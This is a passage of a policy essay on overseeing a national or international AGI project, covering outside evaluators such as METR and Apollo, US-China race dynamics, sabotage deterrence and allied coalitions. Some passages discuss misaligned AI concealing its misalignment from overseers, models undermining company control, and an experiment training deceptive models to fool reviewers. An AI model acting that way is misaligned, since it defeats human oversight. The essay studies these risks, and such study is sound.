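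During those months, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of company leaders and executive-branch officials would decide which worries to take seriously. Some kinds of misaligned AI would try to stop them from noticing the misalignment. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman AI that this small group believes is aligned. If the AI were aligned, the same group could use it to seize power.

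He also explains why involving the president might not help. If a project's leaders had told the president little, a whistleblower could alarm the White House enough to shut the project down. If they had already told the president that the technology was dangerous and that China must not get it, the president would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. The president would also hesitate to consult outside experts, because any of them might leak.

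Kokotajlo once thought openness would make the race worse, but he now believes rivals would race as hard as they could anyway. He would keep model weights secret, but he wants companies to publish their safety cases and the abilities of their internal models, and to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to those models. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into looking for faults. He thinks China would learn little, since its spies probably already know most of what would be disclosed, and points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

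The main security objection came from a LessWrong reader of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, who thought these measures would greatly help other developers. A published result can show competitors which line of research works and help them raise money to pursue it, and wider access to a model makes distillation easier. The reader also worried that transparency might penalise careful companies, since those that spend most to protect secrets may also spend most on safety. Another commenter answered that a closer race between American companies might not reduce their safety spending by much, and that monitoring 10,000 researchers was feasible. The first reader accepted the point about monitoring.

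Another objection is that the project couldn't give thousands of outsiders access, because SL5 security requires an isolated network. Researchers would have to travel to the secure site and pass its vetting, which would greatly reduce the number who could take part.

Secrecy and oversight conflict because each extra reviewer might find a flaw but might also leak. Suppose each outsider has a 2% chance of spotting a flaw that the staff missed and a 0.1% chance of leaking something important. With 50 outsiders, there is a 64% chance that someone spots the flaw and a 5% chance of a leak. With 200, the chances are 98% and 18%. With 1,000, detection hardly improves but the chance of a leak reaches 63%. These numbers are invented, and reviewers who think alike would miss the same flaws. But the calculation suggests that a few hundred well-chosen people could provide most of the technical benefit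 that Kokotajlo wants from 10,000. Those reviewers would do less to prevent a power grab, because people with clearances couldn't warn the public.

### Civilian control of atomic energy

Congress faced a similar problem after the Second World War. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run the atomic programme. Many Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against it, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill for civilian control, which President Truman signed as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

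The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the laboratories, factories and bomb materials under an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. It also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, and required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Committee members could see secrets that other legislators couldn't, and unlike most joint committees, theirs could write bills. An AGI project with a similar committee could send an engineer's warning to Congress the same day.

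The joint committee was a better check than Congress had during the war, but it often pushed for the programme to go faster. In October 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and most of the commissioners also opposed it. McMahon, who then chaired the joint committee, lobbied for the bomb, and Truman approved the work in January 1950. The advice was not binding, so Truman could overrule the experts without persuading anyone. Few people outside the government knew enough to take part in the debate.

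Civilian officials also used secrecy to avoid embarrassment. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the Manhattan Project and then the Atomic Energy Commission injected 18 patients with plutonium, mostly without their informed consent. In April 1947 a commission official ordered that documents about human experiments stay secret if they might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits, whether or not they could help the Soviet Union build a bomb. Most of the patients' names became public only in the 1990s.

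The commission also had to promote nuclear power while regulating its safety. Congress split those jobs between two agencies in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would avoid this conflict because it would not build AGI. A new congressional committee could still end up full of enthusiasts, since the members who most want the project to succeed would probably be the most eager to join.

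### Outside evaluators in 2026

In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an outside organization, access to their most capable internal models, although no law required them to. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it identifies.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators continuing "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started, and set a rule that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. The team's six members use Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to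 Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The access has already led to a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator that Anthropic fully controlled would probably not have published this.

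The weakness of outside reviews like METR's is that readers can't always check the evidence. Anthropic said it had redacted most of the key evidence in METR's study of Anthropic's research speed-up because it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing it.

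Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't take back, and employs people who are too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. A bank supervisor works for an agency that can punish the bank, so the comparison with banking makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, though METR has shown some independence by disagreeing publicly.

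OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised employee-level access in September. The programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

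Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

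Mowshowitz concludes that the programme breaks Altman's promise, though he welcomes it and the choice of assessors. Other safety researchers say much the same in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The rule about employees matters most for catching a cover-up, because if an engineer tells an assessor about a suppressed warning, the company might decline to confirm it.

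### Would this work inside a classified project?

Evaluators could probably work inside a classified project, but they couldn't check it in the same way. METR's and Apollo's main protection is the right to tell the public what they were unable to publish. In a classified project, officials could classify even the existence of a finding, and an evaluator who revealed it could go to prison. Officials would also decide which evaluators got clearances and could revoke them.

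The government already uses cleared outsiders in a similar way. Since 1960 a group of academics called JASON has studied classified questions for the Pentagon and other agencies. Its members can be blunt, but the agencies choose the questions and decide which reports to release. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its main contract with JASON, which survived because the agency responsible for nuclear weapons gave it a new one.

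Evaluators who can't publish need to report to someone with the power to act. Bank supervisors keep most of their findings confidential, but banks still take the findings seriously because the supervisors' agencies can penalize them. In an AGI project, evaluators could report to the board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes and a congressional committee at the same time, so that no single official could suppress a finding. Congress could also guarantee evaluators more access than OpenAI allows. A classified project might therefore have better-informed evaluators than today's companies do, but the public would know less about their findings.

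GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating serious findings. A secret project could adopt all of this except the public reports. It could instead publish a short quarterly statement on whether evaluators had received everything they asked for and whether they objected to any decision. That would reveal little to China, and if the statements stopped, Congress would have a reason to ask why.

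### Open questions

Nobody knows whether warnings would reach the leaders of an AGI project. The State Department already runs exercises to deliver CRITIC messages, which are urgent intelligence alerts, in under ten minutes. A project could run similar drills by planting a false finding with a junior engineer, without telling the managers, and recording who hears of it and how long it takes to reach them. Companies could start running these drills now.

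A board with binding powers is useful only if its members can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. To test this, researchers could train some small models to deceive and others to be honest, then give experts a safety case for each. If the experts approved the deceptive models nearly as often as the honest ones, their votes would offer little protection. The same experiment could test how much AI assistance helps the experts and whether a deceptive assistant can mislead them.

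Researchers could measure how much removing evidence weakens a review by giving one team of reviewers a complete report and another the censored version. METR's assessment of Anthropic would be a good case, if Anthropic let a second team see everything. If both teams reached similar conclusions, classification would be less of an obstacle to oversight than Kokotajlo fears.

It is also unclear whether evaluators change what developers do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on decisions. The best evidence would be a record of every serious objection they raised and what happened next, especially any training run that a developer delayed to its own disadvantage. A year of such records from Anthropic and OpenAI would also help Congress decide which legal powers evaluators need.

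## Would a national project win a race with China or worsen it?

An oversight board might order a three-month delay, but a president who thought China was about to overtake America would be tempted to ignore the order. Aschenbrenner would deal with this by widening America's lead. He writes in *Situational Awareness* that "maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety", because the leading country can use part of its lead to make its AI safe and still finish first.

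### What a six-month lead buys

Suppose America is on course to build superintelligence in 12 months and China in 18. America can use half of its six-month lead to pause and test its models, and still finish three months ahead.

This assumes that China carries on as before. If Chinese spies copy the American weights in month six, both countries have six months of work left, and any American pause after that lets China take the lead unless a shortage of chips slows it down. China might also double its spending and staff in response to an American national project. That would probably not double the speed of its research, but even a much smaller gain would matter.

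| What China does | When China finishes | American lead with no pause | American lead with a three-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | Month 18 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Steals the weights, then works at two-thirds of America's speed | Month 15 | 3 months | None |
| Steals the weights, then works at America's speed | Month 12 | None | 3 months behind |
| Doubles its effort and works 20% faster | Month 15 | 3 months | None |
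| Doubles its effort and works 50% faster | Month 12 | None | 3 months behind |
| Doubles its effort and works twice as fast | Month 9 | 3 months behind | 6 months behind |

A lead therefore gives the US more time for safety work only if China can't steal the model and doesn't speed up much in response. Aschenbrenner accepts the point about theft but says less about China's response, and a national project announced as a way to beat China seems likely to provoke one.

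### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the beliefs that lead people to favour a race and argues that the same beliefs are reasons not to run one.

The first belief is that superintelligence will give whoever builds it a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden jump in military power, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or see it coming and interfere. Superintelligence would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, because America couldn't impose its will on a country that could still destroy American cities. The second belief is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If China didn't understand it, China would have no reason to race America.

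But a Chinese government that believed these things would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It would not want nuclear war, but it might judge a limited attack on data centres, with hackers or conventional missiles, less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

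If China can steal American research, it will keep up, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons it might not attack. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but the case for racing assumes that it does. America might hide how far it has got, which is unlikely given the data centres and electricity involved. Or China might think it can win, but then the race is so close that America has no spare time for safety.

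They make a similar argument about losing control of the AI, without taking a position on how likely that is. An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's army. If its abilities grew suddenly enough to give a decisive advantage, there would also be very little time to develop new ways of controlling it, and racing would draw researchers away from that work. Even an AI that obeyed its controllers would give them the same advantage over other Americans that it gave America over China.

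They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, a game in which each side would rather hold back but will race if it expects the other to. They illustrate it with made-up payoffs. If both countries hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Let *p* be America's estimate of the chance that China holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* to America and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%. With those payoffs, America would need only weak evidence that China was keeping an agreement to justify holding back itself.

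The result depends heavily on the value of 2 given to winning alone. If that value were 9, America would need to be more than 50% sure that China was holding back before it did the same. If it were more than 10, America would race whatever China did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) reports a study that found the race could have this structure. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues are closer to Katzke and Futerman. They argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. People who trust America to control a superintelligence and use it well will put a high value on winning alone, and game theory can't show that they are wrong.

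Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about inspections. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That would describe a secret government laboratory fairly well, but not the leading American companies, which do their research and serve their customers with closely related models. Plan A needs a very elaborate inspection system to deal with this overlap.

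This problem goes away if leading in AGI would not give a country a decisive advantage. A Lawfare article argues that military technologies have historically spread fast, that digital ones are even easier to copy, and that competition with China will continue indefinitely, with only small rewards for a temporary lead. If so, China has little reason to attack an American project, but the US also has little reason to start one.

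### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, opposes a Manhattan Project for AI. The three don't believe China would wait while the US either gained the power to dominate it or lost control of a superintelligence. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to either outcome. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

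Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a country would first spy on its rival's AI projects. If a project looked dangerous, the country could sabotage it secretly, then launch cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply, and bomb them only as a last resort. A government that expected this would have less reason to race. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of stopping the project before it succeeds, so it would work even if nobody could prove who did the damage.

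To make this less dangerous, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance what they would do at each stage, and to let each other check how their data centres are used. They intend the arrangement to last for some years, until countries can agree on something more stable.

MAIM conflicts with the security case for a national project. It works only while each side's AI remains vulnerable to sabotage, so a site that could keep out China's best hackers would leave missiles as China's main way to attack it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, who helped run the forecasting workshop on government-led projects, concludes that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not want data centres to reach the highest security level.

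Several critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a country would lose its AI programme whether it gave in to the threat or ignored it and was attacked, so it may as well carry on. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that the threat is still useful because the racing country would have to spend heavily on protection and would have an incentive to choose less alarming methods. That is a fair reply, but it defends MAIM as a way to slow a determined racer, which falls short of the assured malfunction in its name.

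Critics also say that nobody would know when to attack, because AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear strike is unmistakable. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *Refining MAIM*, both consider a clear red line essential to deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing one at the point where AIs design their successors without human help, but they add that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid.

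Crossing the proposed line would also be hard to detect. Anthropic says AI does none of its research fully autonomously, so a spy would have to notice when that changed and decide how large a share was too much. Even with the company's cooperation, METR could give only a wide range for how much AI speeds up the research.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the general version of this objection, that rivals can't reliably see each other's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, and this is a good reply to someone who wants America to race, but it doesn't answer people who want neither a race nor threats of sabotage.

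Researchers also disagree about whether a rival would have time to react. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks automated research could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, which would be too fast. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it would take months to years.

Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he puts the chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage at 60%, and the chance that America will then back down rather than risk a world war at 60%. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The same estimates give a 17% chance that China carries out serious sabotage and America doesn't back down, the outcome most likely to lead to war. These are one researcher's guesses, but a one-in-six chance of that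 outcome should worry anyone proposing a project whose stated purpose is to beat China.

Two other RAND proposals aim to reduce the fear that makes sabotage attractive. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that neither an attack nor a rival's breakthrough would be a disaster. The Cold War offers precedents for both resilience and vulnerability. Missile submarines made each side's weapons hard to destroy, and a 1972 treaty kept cities vulnerable by limiting missile defences. Nobody has worked out convincingly which parts of an AI programme should be protected and which should be left vulnerable.

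### How officials reacted to a Chinese moonshot

RAND has tested how people might make such decisions under pressure. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots. The players played senior officials at a meeting to advise the president, chaired by a simulated national security adviser. They first heard from the intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company told them it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for government support.

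The exercise is part of a larger series for policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry. Girven, who works on the series at RAND, counts 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play, which implies about 13 players per session.

The players had trouble deciding whether to believe either claim. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly, and to have a framework for working with AI companies in place before a crisis. To speed up American AI, they often recommended investment and looser energy rules, and considered giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. These measures would support private companies without putting the government in charge of them.

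The players disagreed about China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, taken fast enough to bypass the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

The split among the players suggests that the decision would depend largely on what officials already believed about a first-mover advantage. In a real crisis, they would have to act on that belief before anyone could test it. But six sessions of role-play can't predict what a real president would do, and the players were told that China was racing, so the sessions aren't evidence that China would race.

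### Is China racing?

When the congressional commission called for an American project in 2024, it offered no evidence that China had a state project of its own. Most of the evidence that has appeared since then suggests that the Chinese government wants AI used throughout its economy.

The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, one of China's main official texts on AI, is about adoption. It aims for more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In March 2026 the government published its 15th five-year plan, the first since American export controls on advanced chips began, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). Whether China has put AGI in a five-year plan depends partly on how a Chinese term is translated. In the LessWrong discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one reader cites an argument that a better translation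 is "general-purpose artificial intelligence", meaning AI that can do many kinds of task. Another reader says the plan matters anyway, because provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on following it.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that China is serious about AGI. It quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. It also argues that the government's interest in applications doesn't show a lack of interest in AGI, because China is pursuing both and the state builds computing centres and funds research. That caution is useful, but Xi's remark was about AI in general, and the official summary of the same speech called for an emphasis on applications.

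Some state-backed institutes do pursue AGI openly. SCSP (2025), a think tank that Schmidt founded, describes two as national programmes: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The second concentrates on cognitive science and neuroscience. Neither is known to have anything like the computing power of a leading company, so they look more like research institutes than a Manhattan Project.

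Most specialists describe a different kind of competition from a race to AGI. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of an escalating AGI race powerful but misleading. Kyle Chan told the House of Representatives' China committee in April 2026 that China was running several AI races: to make models more efficient, to spread their use and to put AI into physical machines. This is partly because Chinese companies are short of chips and capital. Even the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which wanted a Manhattan Project for AGI, now describes "divergent national strategies". Its *Two Loops* (2026) contrasts America's bet on enormous computing power with China's on open models and rapid deployment.

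Some Chinese company leaders do talk about AGI as a turning point. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an imaginary debate between a believer and a sceptic, the believer points to Beijing's long record of investing in chips and AI. The sceptic has the better case on government policy, because no senior Chinese official is known to expect AGI soon.

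Spending figures support the same conclusion. A national AI investment fund that China set up in January 2025 has 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion, to invest over several years. Brookings puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for 2026 alone at $650 billion. The Chinese state also supports AI in many other ways, but even RAND's hypothetical moonshot would have cost less than a third of the four companies' announced spending.

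China is nevertheless close behind. A critic of Plan A put the American lead at perhaps eight months in mid-2026, so the six-month example is realistic. The true gap is hard to measure because part of China's closeness may come from distillation, and American companies have better models that they haven't released. Export controls help America keep its lead because China can't quickly turn extra money into leading chips, so they would also limit how much China could speed up in response to an American project. That limit will weaken if China succeeds in making its own chips, which Chan says it is pursuing aggressively.

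On the public evidence, China has no state project to build AGI. A secret one could exist, and an intelligence agency would know more about it than the specialists do. China also appears to have a lot of room to increase its effort, and an American Manhattan Project could give it a reason to do so. According to The Wire China, China has a strong interest in cooperating on AI risks, which a declared race would probably reduce.

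The same evidence weakens the warnings about war. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. A government that doesn't expect superintelligence won't bomb data centres to prevent it. China might therefore not react to an American project until very late, and then panic.

### What would favour racing or restraint

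How long safety work takes matters at least as much as anything about China. A six-month lead is valuable if researchers need three more months to make a model safe, but nearly useless if they need five years.

| Finding | What it would favour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A few months of extra work makes advanced models much safer | Racing for a lead | America could finish the work and stay ahead |
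| Making them safe takes many years | Restraint | No plausible lead is long enough |
| Beijing merges its leading laboratories or gives one of them most of the country's chips | Racing, unless China will accept limits | America could not count on China holding back |
| China lets inspectors into a large data centre as a trial | Restraint | Each side could have some confidence in the other |
| American sites can keep out China's best hackers | Racing, if China is unlikely to attack | The lead would last, but China could no longer catch up by stealing |
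| Chinese military planners start treating American AI as a threat to their nuclear deterrent | Restraint | Sabotage would be more likely, and so would Chinese interest in a deal |
| The American lead grows without a national project | Restraint | Companies could pause without falling behind |

American officials could probably use satellite images and chip sales to detect a Chinese project on the scale of the leading American companies, though not a small one. They could therefore prepare for a national project and wait for signs of a Chinese one before starting it. If they waited, China would have whatever head start it gained before anyone noticed, which would matter most if an intelligence explosion took only a few months.

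## What role would allied countries have?

America's lead over China in AI depends partly on companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which make the chips, chipmaking machines and memory that American developers need. A national AGI project would depend on these companies too. Aschenbrenner would bring some of these countries into the project, but he says little about what they could stop it from doing.

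### Aschenbrenner's two tiers

*Situational Awareness* proposes an inner tier of democracies that would build superintelligence together. Britain would bring Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would bring their part of the chip supply chain, and NATO members and other close allies would add industrial capacity. In return, they would take part in the work and help check how America used the results. But Aschenbrenner wants the new data centres built in the United States, which would leave the allies with little physical control. Britain's contribution is also less secure than it looks, because DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.

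The outer tier could include countries that aren't democracies. America would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them and promise not to use it offensively against them. They would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about the AI they use and accept limits on technology with military uses. Aschenbrenner bases this arrangement on President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace offer to share civilian nuclear technology and on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons in return for help with nuclear energy.

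The nuclear bargain worked fairly well, since only nine countries have the bomb today, but it didn't stop India from making the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI might be easier to share safely, because customers can use a model over the internet without receiving its weights. However, they could still train their own models on its answers.

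The promise not to attack is harder to copy. During the Cold War, a country without nuclear weapons could look to one superpower for protection from the other. If a single coalition had superintelligence, nobody outside the coalition could force it to keep that promise.

### The Quebec Agreement and its collapse

Aschenbrenner's model for the inner tier is the pact that Roosevelt and Churchill signed at Quebec in August 1943 to pool their work on the atomic bomb. Under the terms in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would allocate scarce materials and settle disputes. Scientists working on the same problems would share their results freely, but exchanges about large plants would need special arrangements. Churchill also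 let the president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war.

Britain could have had better terms for nuclear cooperation with the United States if it had agreed earlier. In 1941 it was ahead in nuclear science and showed little interest when Roosevelt proposed a joint project, according to the historian Brown in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. A year later, it couldn't spare the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant, and the Americans were reluctant to let British scientists join them.

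Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in September 1944 to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat, but Brown writes that Roosevelt never told anyone in his government. Both leaders were out of power within a year. In November 1945 President Truman signed a new memorandum promising "full and effective cooperation". When Britain asked for help with plutonium reactors, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science. The exchange appears in a State Department memorandum by Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*.

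Congress then passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946, text at Atomic Archive), which put the American programme under civilian control. It also banned exchanges with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Passing secret data to help a foreign country could bring a long prison sentence, or death if the offender meant to harm the United States. The act made exceptions only for later agreements that the Senate or Congress approved.

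Senator Brien McMahon, who wrote the bill, did not see the Quebec Agreement until Churchill showed it to him in 1952. Churchill later told Parliament that McMahon had answered, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act" (Hansard, 1954). Churchill had a motive to repeat the remark, because he was trying to blame his Labour opponents for losing the agreement. But McMahon had also said publicly that nobody told his committee about the wartime agreements. The agreements might not have survived even if the committee had known about them, because news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke while Congress was considering the bill and strengthened the opponents of sharing.

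Britain still had uranium. From July 1946 Britain and America split new ore equally, and Britain's half piled up while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 Britain let America have most of the ore in return for technical information in agreed areas. The new arrangement replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain also lost its veto over the use of the bomb. Arneson acknowledges that America then shared less than Britain wanted.

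By then the British government had secretly begun its own bomb programme, and it tested a weapon in October 1952. Lasting cooperation came only with the Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958, whose preamble in the United Nations Treaty Series cites the "substantial progress" both countries had made with atomic weapons. The agreement is still in force, and the US Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) calls it America's most comprehensive agreement of its kind. A 2024 amendment removed the end date for transfers of nuclear material and equipment, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024).

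### What would make a promise hold

An AGI coalition could avoid some of these mistakes. The Quebec Agreement was too secret for either country to ratify, as Churchill explained in Hansard, but Congress could debate and approve an AGI agreement in public. The text could also state exactly which models and information allies would receive, so that a later president couldn't reinterpret a phrase like "full and effective cooperation". Even then, a later Congress could override the agreement.

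Allies would also need to keep something America wanted. Britain's uranium gave it some bargaining power for about two years, and its own bomb gave it much more. This precedent is discouraging for AGI because it suggests that an ally's surest way to get a share of American superintelligence is to come close to building its own, which the coalition is supposed to make unnecessary.

Allies would also have to keep the project's secrets. In 1950 Klaus Fuchs, who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, was exposed as a Soviet spy, which ended what little chance remained of a joint US-British nuclear weapons programme. If Chinese spies stole a model through one ally's laboratory, Congress might cut off all the allies from the project.

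### The Intelsat model

The philosopher Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar prefer a different Cold War precedent, Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964, only two years after Congress committed America to a global system. Members invested money and received satellite service, technical information and a return on their investment. COMSAT, a private company created by the US government, managed the network and hired other companies to develop the satellites.

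Each country's share of the vote depended on how much it was expected to use the system. America began with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, so the other members could not outvote it. But 14 kinds of important decision needed 12.5 percentage points on top of America's share, so America had to win over at least some Europeans. After 60 days of deadlock, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a launch but could not block it if those three sided with America.

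Intelsat's founders reached an agreement quickly by making it temporary. The United States agreed to negotiate permanent terms later, and did so. From 1973 the new terms capped the US vote at 40%, and COMSAT gradually lost management of the network. By then Intelsat already had global coverage, which it had achieved in time to broadcast the 1969 moon landing.

America had less to lose by being generous because it expected its lead in satellites to shrink anyway. A country that expected AGI to increase its lead would have less reason to accept a smaller vote later. Armed forces could also keep separate satellites, whereas the same AGI might be used both to run a business and to plan a war. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge both problems and think limiting the membership would ease the military problem. They present Intelsat as a model worth considering but don't claim that it is clearly better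 than the Manhattan Project.

### MacAskill's plan for an international project

MacAskill turned the model into a detailed proposal in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. Other countries, including China, could join later. Taiwan makes most of the world's best chips, but it would not be a founder, in the hope that China would then be more likely to join.

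| Who holds the equity | Share | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10%, half divided equally and half by population | Not clearly specified |
| Later investors | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only, not companies |

America could make most decisions alone. The exceptions would be major decisions, which include which company builds the AI, what limits to put on its goals, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block a major decision.

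Starting or delaying a training run is not on the list. The members would have to approve a general safety policy by a two-thirds majority, but within that policy the US could decide on its own to delay a run by three months. The allies would have more influence over how the project used a finished model than over the decision about whether the next one was safe to build.

America could also meet the two-thirds rule without any ally's support. If companies bought the whole 23%, at most 77% of the equity would carry votes, and America's 52% would give it at least 67.5% of the votes. The separate requirement for two-thirds of the founders to agree would still protect the allies, but MacAskill's draft treaty omits it, probably by mistake. Allies would need to correct this before signing.

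Members would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times the compute that trained GPT-4. They would also have to accept checks to confirm that the model couldn't automate much AI research. The project would hire one or more companies, pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt, and own the resulting models. Bostrom's plan also offers foreigners shares, but in AGI companies rather than in an intergovernmental project.

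A country could get benefits without joining. To be in good standing, it would have to stay below the training limit unless it had permission, prove its compliance, and not attack members. It would get access to some models, the right to trade in products made with AI, a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a share of the profits. India has more than a sixth of the world's people, but under this formula it would get only about 1% of the equity. Countries that refused the terms would lose all AI-related trade.

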